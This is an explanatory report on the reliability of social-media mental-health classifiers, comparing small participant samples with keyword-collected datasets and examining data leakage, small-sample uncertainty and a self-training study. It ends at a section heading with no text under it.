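# How reliably mental-health classifiers carry over between small participant samples and keyword-collected social media data

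## Two ways to obtain labelled accounts

A mental-health classifier for social media is a program that scores an account's posts. Its makers interpret the score as a sign that the account's owner has a condition such as depression or schizophrenia. Research on these classifiers began in about 2013. Depression has been the most common target, and Twitter the most common platform. Researchers hope to reach people who need help sooner than a clinic would, and to track the mental health of whole populations.

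To build a classifier, researchers need accounts labelled as belonging either to people who have the condition or to people who do not (the controls). There are two main ways to get these labels. Researchers can recruit people, ask for their consent and their account data, and assess them by questionnaire, interview or medical record. This gives a participant sample. Or they can search a platform for words, hashtags or phrases and keep the accounts that turn up, without contacting anyone. This gives a keyword-collected sample. Participant samples tend to be small and carefully labelled, while keyword-collected samples can include many thousands of accounts, with labels inferred from online behaviour. Researchers may want to train a classifier on one kind of sample and apply it to the other, but this only works if a score that is accurate in one means the same thing in the other. This report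 examines whether it does.

### From posts to a score

A classifier cannot work on text directly, so researchers first turn a person's posts into numbers, called features. The simplest features are counts of words and short word sequences. Many studies use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion or family. Each feature is then a category's share of all the words a person writes, so a student who uses 30 negative-emotion words per 1,000 has a value of 3% for that category. Newer studies use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from posts. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "couldn't get out of bed again" can end up close to other complaints of exhaustion even if no dictionary lists the phrase. Posting times and follower counts can also serve as features.

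*Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 papers from 2013 to 2018. Of these, 68 used language features and 37 used behavioural features. The number of features ranged from 7 to over 15,000.

The student's features and label form one row in a table that has a row for each account. A training algorithm searches for the weighting of features that best separates cases from controls. The trained classifier then gives each new account a score, say 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier flags accounts that score above a chosen threshold, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more healthy people.

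Results depend a good deal on which posts are included. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) compared users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had disclosed depression with controls. The disclosers' share of negative-emotion words was 2.5 percentage points higher than the controls' in posts to a depression community, but only 1.1 points higher in posts on the disclosers' own timelines.

### Recruiting participants

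Researchers recruit participants through clinics, universities or paid crowdsourcing sites. After consenting, each participant gives the researchers access to their account or an export downloaded from the platform. An export can contain everything the account has posted, including any non-public posts. The participant then fills in a questionnaire, such as the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) or the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), or a clinician supplies a diagnosis. Researchers treat the result as clinical ground truth and score the classifier against it, though questionnaires and diagnoses can be wrong. Participants who score low usually become the controls, so cases and controls are recruited the same way and take the same test.

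Recruiting participants takes staff time and ethics review, but the main difficulty is that people refuse. Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* that few people are willing to take part, which keeps samples small. In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) pooled 11 studies that had collected their own text from interviews, messages or social media and labelled it by clinician diagnosis or PHQ-9. The samples ranged from 77 to 749 people, with a median of 110.

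### Searching for accounts

The keyword route takes three forms, and all of them produce proxy labels, meaning labels inferred from what people do online.

- Researchers can collect posts that contain a topic word or hashtag. The rule for labelling the author varies widely. Di Cara (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, cites one dataset that required "depress" more than five times in two weeks, followed by a psychologist's check, and another that accepted a single use of "depression" with no check.
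- Researchers can search for self-disclosure, a public statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression", and then download the rest of that user's public posts. *SMHD* (2018) applied this method to nine conditions on Reddit.
- Researchers can take the followers of a support account or the members of a support community. Jin and colleagues started from Weibo communities devoted to particular disorders, then used a language model to look for explicit evidence such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Only 19% of the people posting in the depression communities had written anything of the kind.

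These searches need little more than computing time and access to the platform's application programming interface (API), the channel through which a program requests data. Checking the results by hand takes more work. In Di Cara's review, 54 of the 80 datasets built on keywords or self-disclosure had human annotators, and in 22 of those, the annotators had some mental-health expertise. Expert checking brings sample sizes back down. In *CNSocialDepress*, by Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), four researchers with psychological training re-read the posts of 233 Weibo users without seeing the existing labels, and changed some of those labels. They judged only from the posts, so the new labels are also proxies.

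Researchers collect control accounts separately, without knowing how many of the account holders are depressed. Some teams choose accounts at random, or choose people who have recently written "the" or "today is my birthday". Jin and colleagues used 20 everyday words such as "breakfast".

*Social Media for Mental Health* (Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) describes an Instagram dataset from each route. A hashtag search gathered 95,046 depression-tagged photos from 24,920 users in one month, about four per person. In the other study, 166 consenting users answered a questionnaire and shared 43,950 photos, about 265 per person. A self-disclosure search falls between the two, since it recovers long public timelines but nothing private. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, 2024) catalogues datasets of both kinds, several of which appear in this table.

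| Platform and year | People | Label source | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Participant samples* | | | |
| Twitter, 2015 | 209 | Questionnaire (CES-D, a depression scale) | Owen |
| Twitter, 2019 | 887 | Questionnaire (BDI) | Bucur and colleagues |
| Facebook, 2020 | 223 | Medical records | Bucur and colleagues |
| Twitter, 2024 | 72 | Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Bucur and colleagues |
| *Keyword-collected samples* | | | |
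| Reddit, 2017 | 9,210 cases, 107,274 controls | Self-disclosure | Owen |
| Reddit, 2018 (*SMHD*) | 49,524 cases, 335,952 controls | Self-disclosure | Owen |
| Reddit, 2022 | About 81,000 | Community participation | Bucur and colleagues |
| Weibo, 2025 | 116 cases, 117 controls | Self-disclosure, then expert reading | Xu and colleagues |
| Weibo, 2026 (*MATCHA*) | 46,025, controls included; some counted twice | Community participation, with disclosers marked | Jin and colleagues |

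### How common each kind of label is

Proxy labels are the most common type in every review, though the reviews define their categories differently. Of the 75 papers from 2013 to 2018 that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 25 used community or network membership, 17 used self-disclosure and 10 used keywords. Fourteen used screening questionnaires and one used diagnostic codes from health records. Twenty-seven relied on human judges, a category that covers anything from clinical interviews to crowd workers reading posts. Many papers combined sources, so the numbers overlap.

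Di Cara counted datasets instead of papers, so a dataset used in several papers counted only once. Of 119 Twitter datasets in papers published from 2013 to 2021, 51 were labelled using keywords, 29 using self-disclosure and 2 using affiliation with other accounts. Only 16 (13%) included information from outside the tweets. In 4 of these, deaths by suicide were identified through news reports or bereaved families.

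Results for 2019 to 2024 are similar. Bucur and colleagues found 59 new English-language depression datasets, of which 20 used self-disclosure, 18 manual annotation and 6 questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues, whose search ran to December 2025, excluded 253 of 451 full texts because their labels were not based on clinician diagnosis or the PHQ-9. That figure overstates the shortage of validated labels because it includes studies that used other validated questionnaires, such as the BDI-II.

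### What the accuracy figures measure

One of the social media studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had 749 participants, 9.2% of them depressed according to a questionnaire. The classifier was both trained and tested within that sample. It had a sensitivity of 0.57 (the share of true cases it flagged) and a specificity of 0.77 (the share of non-cases it left unflagged). If those rates held across all 749 people, the counts would be roughly these:

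| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed by questionnaire | 39 | 30 | 69 |
| Not depressed by questionnaire | 156 | 524 | 680 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 39 out of 195, or 20%. Accuracy is 75%, lower than the 91% that a program would reach by flagging nobody. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which is 0.30 here.

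F1 also depends on how common depression is in the sample. If half the people were depressed, the same classifier's positive predictive value would rise to 71% and its F1 to 0.63, even with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Some research teams deliberately collect equal numbers of cases and controls, so their F1 scores cannot be compared directly with those from samples where cases are scarce. *Exploring Large Language Models for Detecting Mental Disorders* (2024) reports a best F1 of 0.65 for the depressed class among users of the Russian network VKontakte, with BDI answers as labels, and the same caution applies to that figure.

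The AUC avoids this problem because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the proportion of cases. It is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The choice of controls still affects it. Separating depressed people from accounts found by searching for "breakfast" may well be easier than separating them from other volunteers in the same study.

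These numbers also depend on where the test accounts come from. In internal validation, researchers test on held-out cases from the dataset that supplied the training cases. A common version is five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the people into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has served as the test. They have to divide the data by person, because if one user's posts appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by matching that user's style. Di Cara found that papers rarely explained how researchers had divided their data. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) judged that 8 of 47 studies had divided their data inadequately or had not reported how they divided it.

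If every case entered the dataset by writing "depress" five times, and the word stays in the text, a classifier can score highly on that word alone. Internal validation will not expose the problem, even with a clean split between training and test data, because the test cases came through the same search. Di Cara notes that papers rarely made clear whether they had removed the search terms.

External validation means testing a classifier on people who were recruited, or whose data were collected, in a different way. It directly checks for dataset shift, which is any difference between the training data and the new data that changes the classifier's accuracy. External validation is rare. All 15 models that Zhang and colleagues pooled had been scored by some form of cross-validation, and Sinag and Babaran-Sinag's *Bias-Aware Systematic Review of AI-Based Mental Health Detection Using Social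 Media* lists the absence of external validation among the major gaps in 308 studies from 2015 to 2025.

### What researchers can still collect

Twitter became the field's main source largely because its data were free and easy to search. Its academic tool supplied about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023), which also reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies after the company restricted access. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) reported that enterprise access cost $42,000 a month from spring 2023. They counted 13% fewer studies using Twitter data in 2023 than in 2022, and expected the decline to continue because much of the data in the 2023 papers probably predated the restrictions. Reddit has also tightened its terms and rate limits.

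Access to older datasets is also limited, because some teams released only post IDs, which other researchers must now pay to turn back into text. Of the 59 depression datasets that Bucur and colleagues found, 16 were openly available. This encourages researchers to reuse the datasets they can get. *NarrationDep* (2024), for example, used a Twitter dataset from 2017, with an 80:20 split and five-fold cross-validation. The dataset's roughly 2,000 depressed users were identified from posts written between 2009 and 2016, while the tweets of its 2,000 controls were collected in December 2016, so the two groups may differ in time period as well as in depression.

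Large new collections come from other platforms. *MindSET* (2025) is a Reddit dataset more than twice the size of earlier benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues collected their 1.8 million posts through Weibo's official API. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) attributes the field's reliance on social media partly to a shortage of clinical text, caused by privacy rules and the labour of annotation.

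Recruiting participants is less affected by API prices, because account owners can download their own data without a research API. Owen recommends inviting users to donate their data, perhaps through a feature built into the platform. Donated histories don't include a diagnosis, though, so someone would still have to assess each donor.

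## What a few dozen people with long histories can establish

Thirty participants who export their full histories can give researchers hundreds of thousands of posts. Having more posts from each person helps researchers measure more precisely how that person writes, but they need more people to learn better which writing habits go with depression and to measure a classifier's accuracy more precisely.

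### How much text each person supplies

Depressed people tend to use more first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "my". If these words make up 5% of everything one participant writes, the share researchers measure in a sample of that writing will be somewhat off. The typical size of the error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p measured over n words. With 200 words, it is about 1.5 percentage points, so the measured share will usually fall between 2% and 8%. With 20,000 words, it is about 0.15 points, and the range narrows to between 4.7% and 5.3%.

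The formula treats each word as an independent draw, but pronouns cluster, because a post about a break-up contains more of them than a post about football. The true errors are therefore larger than the formula gives, especially if all 200 words were written on one bad evening.

To illustrate how this noise affects a classifier, suppose controls use these pronouns for 5% of their words on average and depressed people for 6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across individuals in each group. The classifier uses only the pronoun share and flags anyone above 6%.

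| Words per person | AUC | Depressed people flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.66 | 50% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 50% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 0.91 | 50% | 3% |

Every row covers the same people. Even with unlimited text, the AUC would reach only 0.92, because some controls really do write "I" more often than some depressed people. Collecting more than 20,000 words would therefore barely improve the AUC.

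The last column matters most when a classifier is applied to a different sample. A team that chose the 6% threshold on long histories would expect to flag 3% of healthy people. If it then scored accounts with 200 words each, it would flag 27% of them, because short texts produce more extreme values. Keyword searches often return accounts with little data. The Instagram hashtag search, for example, returned about four photos per person. Researchers can reduce the problem by cutting the training histories to the length of the accounts they plan to score and choosing the threshold on the shortened versions. They can also exclude accounts with little text, but their results then apply only to people who post a lot.

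Real data show a weaker and messier version of this pattern. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, trained a model on the tweets and depression questionnaires of 1,006 consenting users, and varied the minimum amount of text per user while keeping the number of users constant. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in depression scores that the model predicts. A negative value means that guessing the average score for everyone would have been better. R² was 0.010 when users needed at least five days of tweets (the shortest such history had 43 words), −0.001 with a minimum of 200 words, 0.044 with 400 and 0.034 with 500. (The article's discussion gives 6.4% for the 400-word minimum, which does not match the 0.044 in its results.)

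More text seems to have helped a little, but the values fluctuate too much to show where the benefit starts or stops. The small number of people probably explains much of the fluctuation. In the main analysis, Kelley and colleagues tested the model on about 300 held-out users and found a correlation of 0.16 between predicted and actual scores. The 95% interval for a sample that size runs from about 0.05 to 0.27, which corresponds to an R² between nearly zero and 0.07. Even for the quarter of users with the most tweets, where the model did best, R² was 0.043, meaning that about 96% of the variation in scores was left unexplained. For the two quarters with the fewest tweets, R² was negative.

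### Why more posts do not replace more people

Posts by the same person resemble each other, so the thousandth post from one participant adds much less information than the first post from a new one. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of unrelated posts that would give the same precision. For N people with m posts each, it is

N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the within-person correlation. It is 0 if a person's posts are no more alike than posts by strangers, and 1 if they are identical in whatever the researchers are measuring.

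If 30 people each supply 1,000 posts, and the correlation between posts by the same person (ρ) is 0.3, the 30,000 posts carry about as much information as 100 unrelated posts (30,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3)). Collecting 2,000 posts from each person would still give about 100, because the result can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ. Recruiting another 30 people with 1,000 posts each would double it to about 200.

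For the diagnosis, ρ is 1, because every post by a participant carries the same label. Thirty people supply 30 diagnoses however much they write. Suppose that 6 of the 15 depressed participants are student nurses and that none of the controls are. Words such as "placement" and "night shift" will then separate the groups quite well. Longer histories would make this worse, because they would allow a more precise estimate of how often the nurses use these words. Only more participants, or controls with similar occupations, would show that the words have nothing to do with depression.

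### One person's posts on both sides of a split

Researchers with few participants and many posts may treat each post, or each day of posts, as a separate case. If they then split the cases at random instead of by person, most participants end up in both the training and test data.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four imaginary people and one feature, walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier trained on three of them and tested on the fourth will be right about half the time, because the slow healthy person looks ill and the fast patient looks healthy. If there are ten recordings of each person, split at random between training and test data, the classifier will be right every time, because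 everyone who walks at 0.4 metres per second in the training data is healthy. It will have learned to identify the four people without learning anything useful about Parkinson's. On social media, mentions of a football team or a pet's name could identify a participant just as well.

The effect was large in real data too. Saeb and colleagues used smartphone recordings of 30 people to classify six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they split the data by recording, the error rate was 2%, even with only two people. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split by recording. Among the papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by recording and 13% for those that split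 by person.

Researchers can test for the problem by shuffling the diagnoses, as Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) did in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They took at least 100 voice recordings from each of 11 people with Parkinson's and 11 controls, then reassigned the diagnoses at random, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. Because the new labels had no connection with disease, a sound test should have given an AUC of about 0.5. Splitting the recordings at random between training and test sets gave AUCs centred on 0.95. The true diagnoses gave an AUC in the middle of the same range, which suggests that the classifier was mostly recognising voices. The inflation shrank in groups of 42 and 240 people, because individuals are harder to pick out of a larger group. In a study of children's movements,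 *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on randomly split recordings identified the child every time.

Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, found the same weakness in studies that predict people's daily mood. An earlier study by Tsakalidis had followed 19 people for four months and reported an R² of 0.76, with days from all participants mixed at random. The 2018 paper used Facebook posts, tweets, private messages and daily questionnaires from 30 people, and phone data from 48 students. Under more realistic tests, existing methods barely beat naive baselines such as always predicting the most common answer. A diagnosis that stays fixed for the whole study leaks more easily than a mood that varies from day to day, because knowing who wrote a post is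 enough to know the diagnosis.

Long histories can also leak information between training and test sets in a less obvious way. If researchers compute features over the previous 14 days, the features for Tuesday and Wednesday share 13 days of data. A random split can put Tuesday in the training set and Wednesday in the test set, even though the two cases are almost identical. Tsakalidis and colleagues point to this flaw in an earlier study that predicted depressive states from 28 people's movements.

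The right way to split the data depends on what the classifier is for. If a clinic wants to follow a patient it already knows, it needs a long history from that patient, and it is reasonable to train on the earlier part and test on the later part. If the aim is to find depression in people the clinic doesn't know, nobody in the test set can also be in the training set. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, argued that splitting by person still leaves an important problem unsolved. Some researchers defend random splits because a classifier trained on a few varied people will miss patterns it needs for the next person, and so look worse than it should. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reply that the solution is to recruit more people. That seems right for screening, where the test should measure how much difficulty the classifier has with new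 people.

### A study of 204 Twitter users

For *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The 105 people in the depressed group gave a date for their first clinical diagnosis and scored at least 22 on the CES-D questionnaire. The 99 controls reported no diagnosis of depression. Together they shared 279,951 tweets, up to 3,200 each. For the depressed group, the researchers analysed only tweets from before the first diagnosis, to see whether a classifier could have detected the illness before a doctor did.

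Each case combined one person's tweets from one day, which gave 74,990 person-days. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on a random 70% of these cases and tested on the other 30%. It flagged 51.8% of the days from depressed participants and left 95.8% of the controls' days unflagged. Grouping tweets by week gave almost the same result.

The article describes the split as random across observations and mentions no step to keep each person's days together. If there was none, nearly everyone had days in both the training and test sets. Depressed participants contributed an average of 224 days each, so about 157 days from a typical one would have been in the training data. The second most important feature was the average number of words per tweet, which could easily help the classifier tell individuals apart. The article does not report how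 the classifier performed on people who were not in its training data, and the published figures probably overstate that performance.

The figures also describe days, while Reece and colleagues compare them with general practitioners' diagnoses of whole patients. A depressed person with 200 days of tweets might have about 100 flagged days, and they give no rule for turning these into a verdict on the person. The results barely varied across five random splits (standard deviation 0.000), but every split used the same 204 people. If the within-person correlation were 0.3, the 74,990 days would carry roughly as much information as 680 unrelated days. A parallel analysis of post-traumatic stress disorder, with 174 people, gave even higher figures, but it followed the same procedure and so can't settle the question.

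### How precise a test on 30 people is

Splitting the data by person leaves few people to test on. Holding out 30% of the Reece participants would have given a test set of about 61 people, and many studies have fewer participants than that in total.

Consider a test on 15 depressed people and 15 controls, in which the classifier correctly leaves 12 of the controls unflagged. Its specificity is 12/15, or 0.80. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives a range of 0.60 to just over 1, an impossible value. The Wilson interval behaves better in small samples. For an observed proportion p among n people, with z = 1.96, it is

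( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.80 and n = 15, the numerator is 0.928 ± 0.240 and the denominator is 1.256, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.93. Among 1,000 healthy people, this classifier might wrongly flag anywhere from 70 to 450.

In this formula, n is the number of controls, not the total number of participants. For sensitivity, n is the number of cases, which can be small even in a large sample. The 749-person study in the previous section had about 69 depressed participants, so its sensitivity of 0.57 has an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.68.

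The AUC needs a different formula, because it compares every case with every control and these comparisons overlap. The Hanley–McNeil standard error for an AUC of A, with n₁ cases and n₀ controls, is

√( ( A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ) / (n₁·n₀) )

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random cases both score higher than one random control, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one random case scores higher than two random controls. For an AUC of 0.80 with 15 people in each group, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The numerator is 1.53 and the denominator is 225, which gives a standard error of 0.082 and a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.96. Thirty people are therefore enough to show that this classifier does better than chance, but not to tell whether it is mediocre or excellent.

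Both formulas assume that a finished classifier is tested on a separate group of people. Small studies usually rely on cross-validation instead, which adds uncertainty because each round trains a slightly different classifier on overlapping data. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the total error by simulation. He generated two groups of artificial cases that a classifier could separate with about 75% accuracy, estimated the accuracy by cross-validation, and compared the estimate with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. The last column below gives the rough error margins he derived from this simulation and from brain-imaging data. They cover 90% of outcomes, while the other two columns are 95% intervals.

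| People, half of them cases | Specificity of 0.80 (Wilson) | AUC of 0.80 (Hanley–McNeil) | Cross-validated accuracy (Varoquaux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 to 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.96 | ±15 points |
| 100 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.71 to 0.89 | ±10 points |
| 300 | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.85 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.83 | ±3 points |

Published error bars are often narrower than this because many researchers take the spread of results across the five or ten rounds of cross-validation as the uncertainty. The rounds share most of their training data, so their results are too similar to show the full uncertainty. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at best about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) extended the simulations to the AUC, where the error bars were also too narrow.

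If a study splits its participants into training and test sets only once, its result depends on who lands in the test set. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, a 2024 mammography study, found that this could distort measured performance even with 700 patients.

### Choosing among many features and models

The intervals above also assume that the researchers tested only one classifier. In practice they try several sets of features, algorithms and settings, and tend to report the best. Suppose a team tests 20 classifiers, each with a true AUC of 0.70, on 15 cases and 15 controls. If the errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 0.88 on average. The errors are related, because all 20 classifiers are tested on the same 30 people, so the inflation would be smaller but not zero. Readers might be unable to detect it from a report on only the best classifier.

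Varoquaux demonstrated this with brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in half of the scanning sessions, so no method should have done better than 50% accuracy, and ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The best variant reached 52% with 12 sessions of data, 57% with six, and 71% with four.

Choosing features carries a similar risk. If a team tests 1,000 word features that are all unrelated to depression, about 50 will still differ between cases and controls at the usual 5% significance level. This does little harm if the team chooses features using only the people in the training set. If it also uses the people in the test set, the chosen words will separate cases from controls there too, because those people's data influenced the choice.

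Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much flawed validation inflates accuracy. They used random numbers in place of real data, so the correct accuracy was 50%. When they chose the best features from the whole dataset and then cross-validated, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation removed the bias. In this method, researchers set aside some people, choose the features and settings using only the others, test on the people they set aside, and then repeat the whole process with a different group. Choosing features on the whole dataset inflated accuracy much more than choosing settings that way.

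They repeated the exercise with data that contained a real difference between the groups. Nested cross-validation levelled off at about 77% accuracy at around 700 cases, while the flawed procedure often gave 100% with fewer than 60.

Small samples can produce perfect scores even without this mistake. In *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*, a 2010 study of protein measurements, a classifier built from seven patients and seven controls scored 100% when it was tested on each person in turn after training on the other 13. The researchers could not confirm the result on a separate, blinded set of samples.

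Social media studies are at risk because they can have thousands of features to choose from. Proper tuning also seems uncommon. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* reports on a review in which only 28% of studies had adequately adjusted their models' settings.

A large language model that scores posts without training on the participants avoids part of the problem. But researchers still have to choose a model, a prompt and a threshold, and if they pick the combination that works best on 30 participants, its score on them will be inflated in the same way. Confidence intervals from a 30-person test are also just as wide for a language model as for a word count.

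### Why small studies report higher accuracy

If small studies are noisier and researchers publish their best results, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones. They do in at least two neighbouring fields. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median sample of 80. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. Varoquaux found that reported accuracy similarly fell as samples grew across several reviews of brain-imaging studies. The depression studies were an exception, but none of them had a large sample.

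A more innocent explanation for small studies' higher accuracy is that they often recruit similar people from one place, while large studies include more varied people who are harder to classify. Varoquaux notes that few researchers have compared the two using the same analysis, and that in one autism study that did, pooling data from many sites improved the predictions. Under either explanation, a classifier's accuracy in a small participant sample is a poor guide to how well it would work on thousands of strangers, because that accuracy was either never real or real only for a narrow group of people.

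### Short histories and many comparisons

Some participant studies lack long histories. For *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018), Seabrook, Kern and colleagues recruited users of MoodPrism, a mood-tracking app. Of the 1,518 people who downloaded it, 223 agreed to share social media data. Of these, 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users had completed the PHQ-9 and posted enough to be included. To protect privacy, the app used each person's phone to count the emotion words in their posts and sent the researchers only the counts.

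The study had no classifier. The researchers looked for correlations between depression scores and three measures of emotion words: how often people used them, how much that varied overall, and how sharply it changed from one post to the next. They called the last measure instability and adjusted it for the time between posts. On Facebook, people with more unstable use of negative words had higher depression scores, with a correlation of 0.44 and a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.69. On Twitter, the correlation was −0.20, with an interval of −0.46 to 0.09. The only significant Twitter result was that people whose use of negative words varied more overall had lower depression scores, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

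Both shortages affect these results. The Facebook users had posted about 19 updates each (about 360 words), and the Twitter users about 27 tweets (about 400 words). At 360 words, a negative-word share of 3.5% has a standard error of about 1 point, so much of the apparent variation between posts could be noise. The researchers also ran 12 tests, using three measures for positive words and three for negative words on each platform. In 12 tests, chance would produce about 0.6 significant results on average, and they found two. The Facebook correlation could therefore be real, and its interval barely overlaps the Twitter one, which hints at a true difference between the platforms. Seabrook and colleagues say the finding needs replication in larger samples. If the difference holds up, a classifier that treated unstable emotion as a sign of depression on Facebook would gain nothing from it on Twitter,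 and might do worse.

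## Extending labels from 23 students to 19,000 Twitter users

Researchers who can't recruit thousands of people can try self-training. They train a first classifier on a few labeled participants, use it to label a much larger set of accounts, and train a second classifier on those accounts. The first classifier's labels are called pseudo-labels because the researchers treat them as true without assessing the account holders.

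*Inferring mood instability on social media by leveraging ecological momentary assessments* (Saha, Chan and colleagues, 2017) used self-training to extend labels from 23 students at Georgia Tech, a US university, to 19,000 Twitter users. It is one of the most direct attempts to apply a participant-trained classifier to a keyword-collected sample. The students' posts came from Facebook, so the two samples differed in platform as well as population.

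### From mood ratings to labels

Saha and colleagues recruited 51 students with an average age of 22. For five weeks in spring 2016, the students rated their mood on their phones by picking the photo that best matched how they felt. Each choice gave a score for valence (how pleasant the mood was) and one for arousal (how energetic it was). The students supplied 1,606 ratings, about 32 each.

Mood instability is the tendency of a person's mood to change sharply from one rating to the next. A two-point change within two hours suggests more instability than the same change over two days, so the researchers adjusted each change for the time that had passed:

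(x₂ − x₁) / ((t₂ − t₁)/M)^λ

Here x₁ and x₂ are consecutive ratings, t₁ and t₂ are their times, M is the median gap between ratings, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a student's valence rises from 1 to 3 over 48 hours, and the median gap is 24 hours. If λ is 0.5, the change of 2 shrinks to 2/√2, or about 1.4.

The researchers then calculated how far each student's adjusted changes typically lay from that student's average change. A student whose changes alternate between +2 and −2 scores 2, while one whose mood improves by the same amount every day scores 0. The researchers combined the scores for valence and arousal, and labelled students above the median as highly unstable.

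A median split labels about half of any group as highly unstable. The label therefore means "more changeable than the typical student in this study" and doesn't show whether a student's moods are clinically unusual. There is no agreed standard to use instead. *Statistical Conceptualisation of Mood Instability*, a systematic review, describes mood instability as a core component of bipolar and borderline personality disorders but reports that researchers define it inconsistently.

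### The first classifier

Only 23 of the students supplied Facebook updates, about 13,000 in total. Saha and colleagues turned these into LIWC features and tried six classifiers, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
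| Polynomial SVM | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Radial SVM | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The best was the linear SVM, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Its accuracy of 0.68 corresponds to about 16 of the 23 students. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 0.48 to 0.83, so it includes the 0.50 that coin tosses would give. It was also the best of six attempts, which makes it likely to be too high. (Two of the standard deviations, 0.54 and 0.64, are larger than any set of accuracies between 0 and 0.83 could produce, so that column must contain an error.)

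The large standard deviation for the linear SVM is unsurprising. Dividing 23 students into five groups leaves about five in each, so one student can change a round's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Saha and colleagues used self-training to address this instability.

### How the labels reached Twitter

The Twitter data consisted of more than 37 million tweets from over 19,000 users in three groups. One group had disclosed bipolar disorder, another had disclosed borderline personality disorder, and the third was a control group drawn from a random stream of tweets. Saha and colleagues labelled these users in four steps.

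1. They sorted the accounts into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that starts with two centres and assigns each account to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its accounts, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.
2. They used the first classifier to label the two centres. A centre is an average language profile, not a real person.
3. They gave every account the label of its cluster's centre.
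4. They trained a final classifier to predict these labels from the accounts' language.

K-means finds the clusters without any information about mood. The students' mood ratings are used only in the second step, to determine which cluster is labeled "highly unstable" and which "less unstable". This works well if the largest difference in how Twitter users write reflects mood instability. If the largest difference is something else, such as whether people write about their private lives, the pseudo-labels will mostly measure that.

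### What the 96% accuracy measures

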